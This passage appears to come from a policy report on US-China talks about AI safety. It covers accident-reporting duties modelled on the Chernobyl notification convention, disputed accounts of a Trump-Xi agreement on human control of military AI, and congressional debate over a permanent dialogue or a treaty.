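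Governments also tend to hide embarrassing accidents. Soviet officials said nothing publicly about the April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant until radiation set off alarms in Sweden two days later. That September, countries negotiated a convention requiring them to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect others and to report details such as the time, place and nature of the accident. An AI agreement could set similar requirements. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended before the summit that the two countries find a way to define urgent safety concerns. A clear duty to report is more important for AI because an accident might not leave anything as easy to detect as radiation.

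Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

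If the leaders did agree on this, they went beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, and partly met the senators' request for human control over autonomous systems. But with only a spoken account from one side, the two sides could still disagree about what the agreement means. For example, a commander who approves a list of 100 targets in a minute has taken part in the decision but exercised little control over it.

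The autumn meetings produced an exchange of views and an unfinished crisis channel. The published results did not include the contact between researchers, verified standards or pause sought in the five requests. The House Democrats got more of what they had asked for than the senators did, mainly because they had asked for a channel.

### How members responded

IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) describes a sharp divide among senators over Trump's engagement with Xi, covering trade and religious freedom as well as AI. Chuck Schumer wanted Trump to "draw a hard line" on technology for China. Warren, who had signed the letter seeking an agreement on AI safety, insisted that Congress should set chip policy by law rather than leave it to negotiators, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). These two positions are compatible, but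 setting chip policy by law would leave American negotiators with less to offer China in exchange for an agreement.

Walkinshaw's November comments were the clearest call to build on the summit. He wants a permanent dialogue, as Defense One's *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (2026) reports. Permanent talks matter because the talks so far have depended on leaders' schedules. More than two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the first AI dialogue under Trump, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had previewed in July. Between those two meetings, models went from helping programmers to finding and exploiting security flaws on their own.

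Congress could make a dialogue last longer by funding a permanent staff for it and requiring regular reports. It might also need to change the Wolf Amendment so that the White House science office could freely lend its technical staff to the talks.

A binding treaty would be much harder because it needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. Hickenlooper thinks Democrats could have as many as 56 seats in the new Senate, which would still leave them 11 short. They would need Republicans such as Lankford, and probably some with views closer to Banks's, who would want strong evidence that inspectors could catch cheating. Trump could instead make an executive agreement without a Senate vote, but the next president could drop it more easily than a treaty.

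The Senate's Democratic leadership could affect what happens next, because the majority leader largely controls which bills reach the floor. In November Van Hollen was competing with Schumer for that job. Hickenlooper wrote to both that the next leader needed a plan for regulating AI from the first day. His letter, which did not mention China, asked for outside evaluations of models, rules to hold companies accountable and perhaps a select committee on AI.
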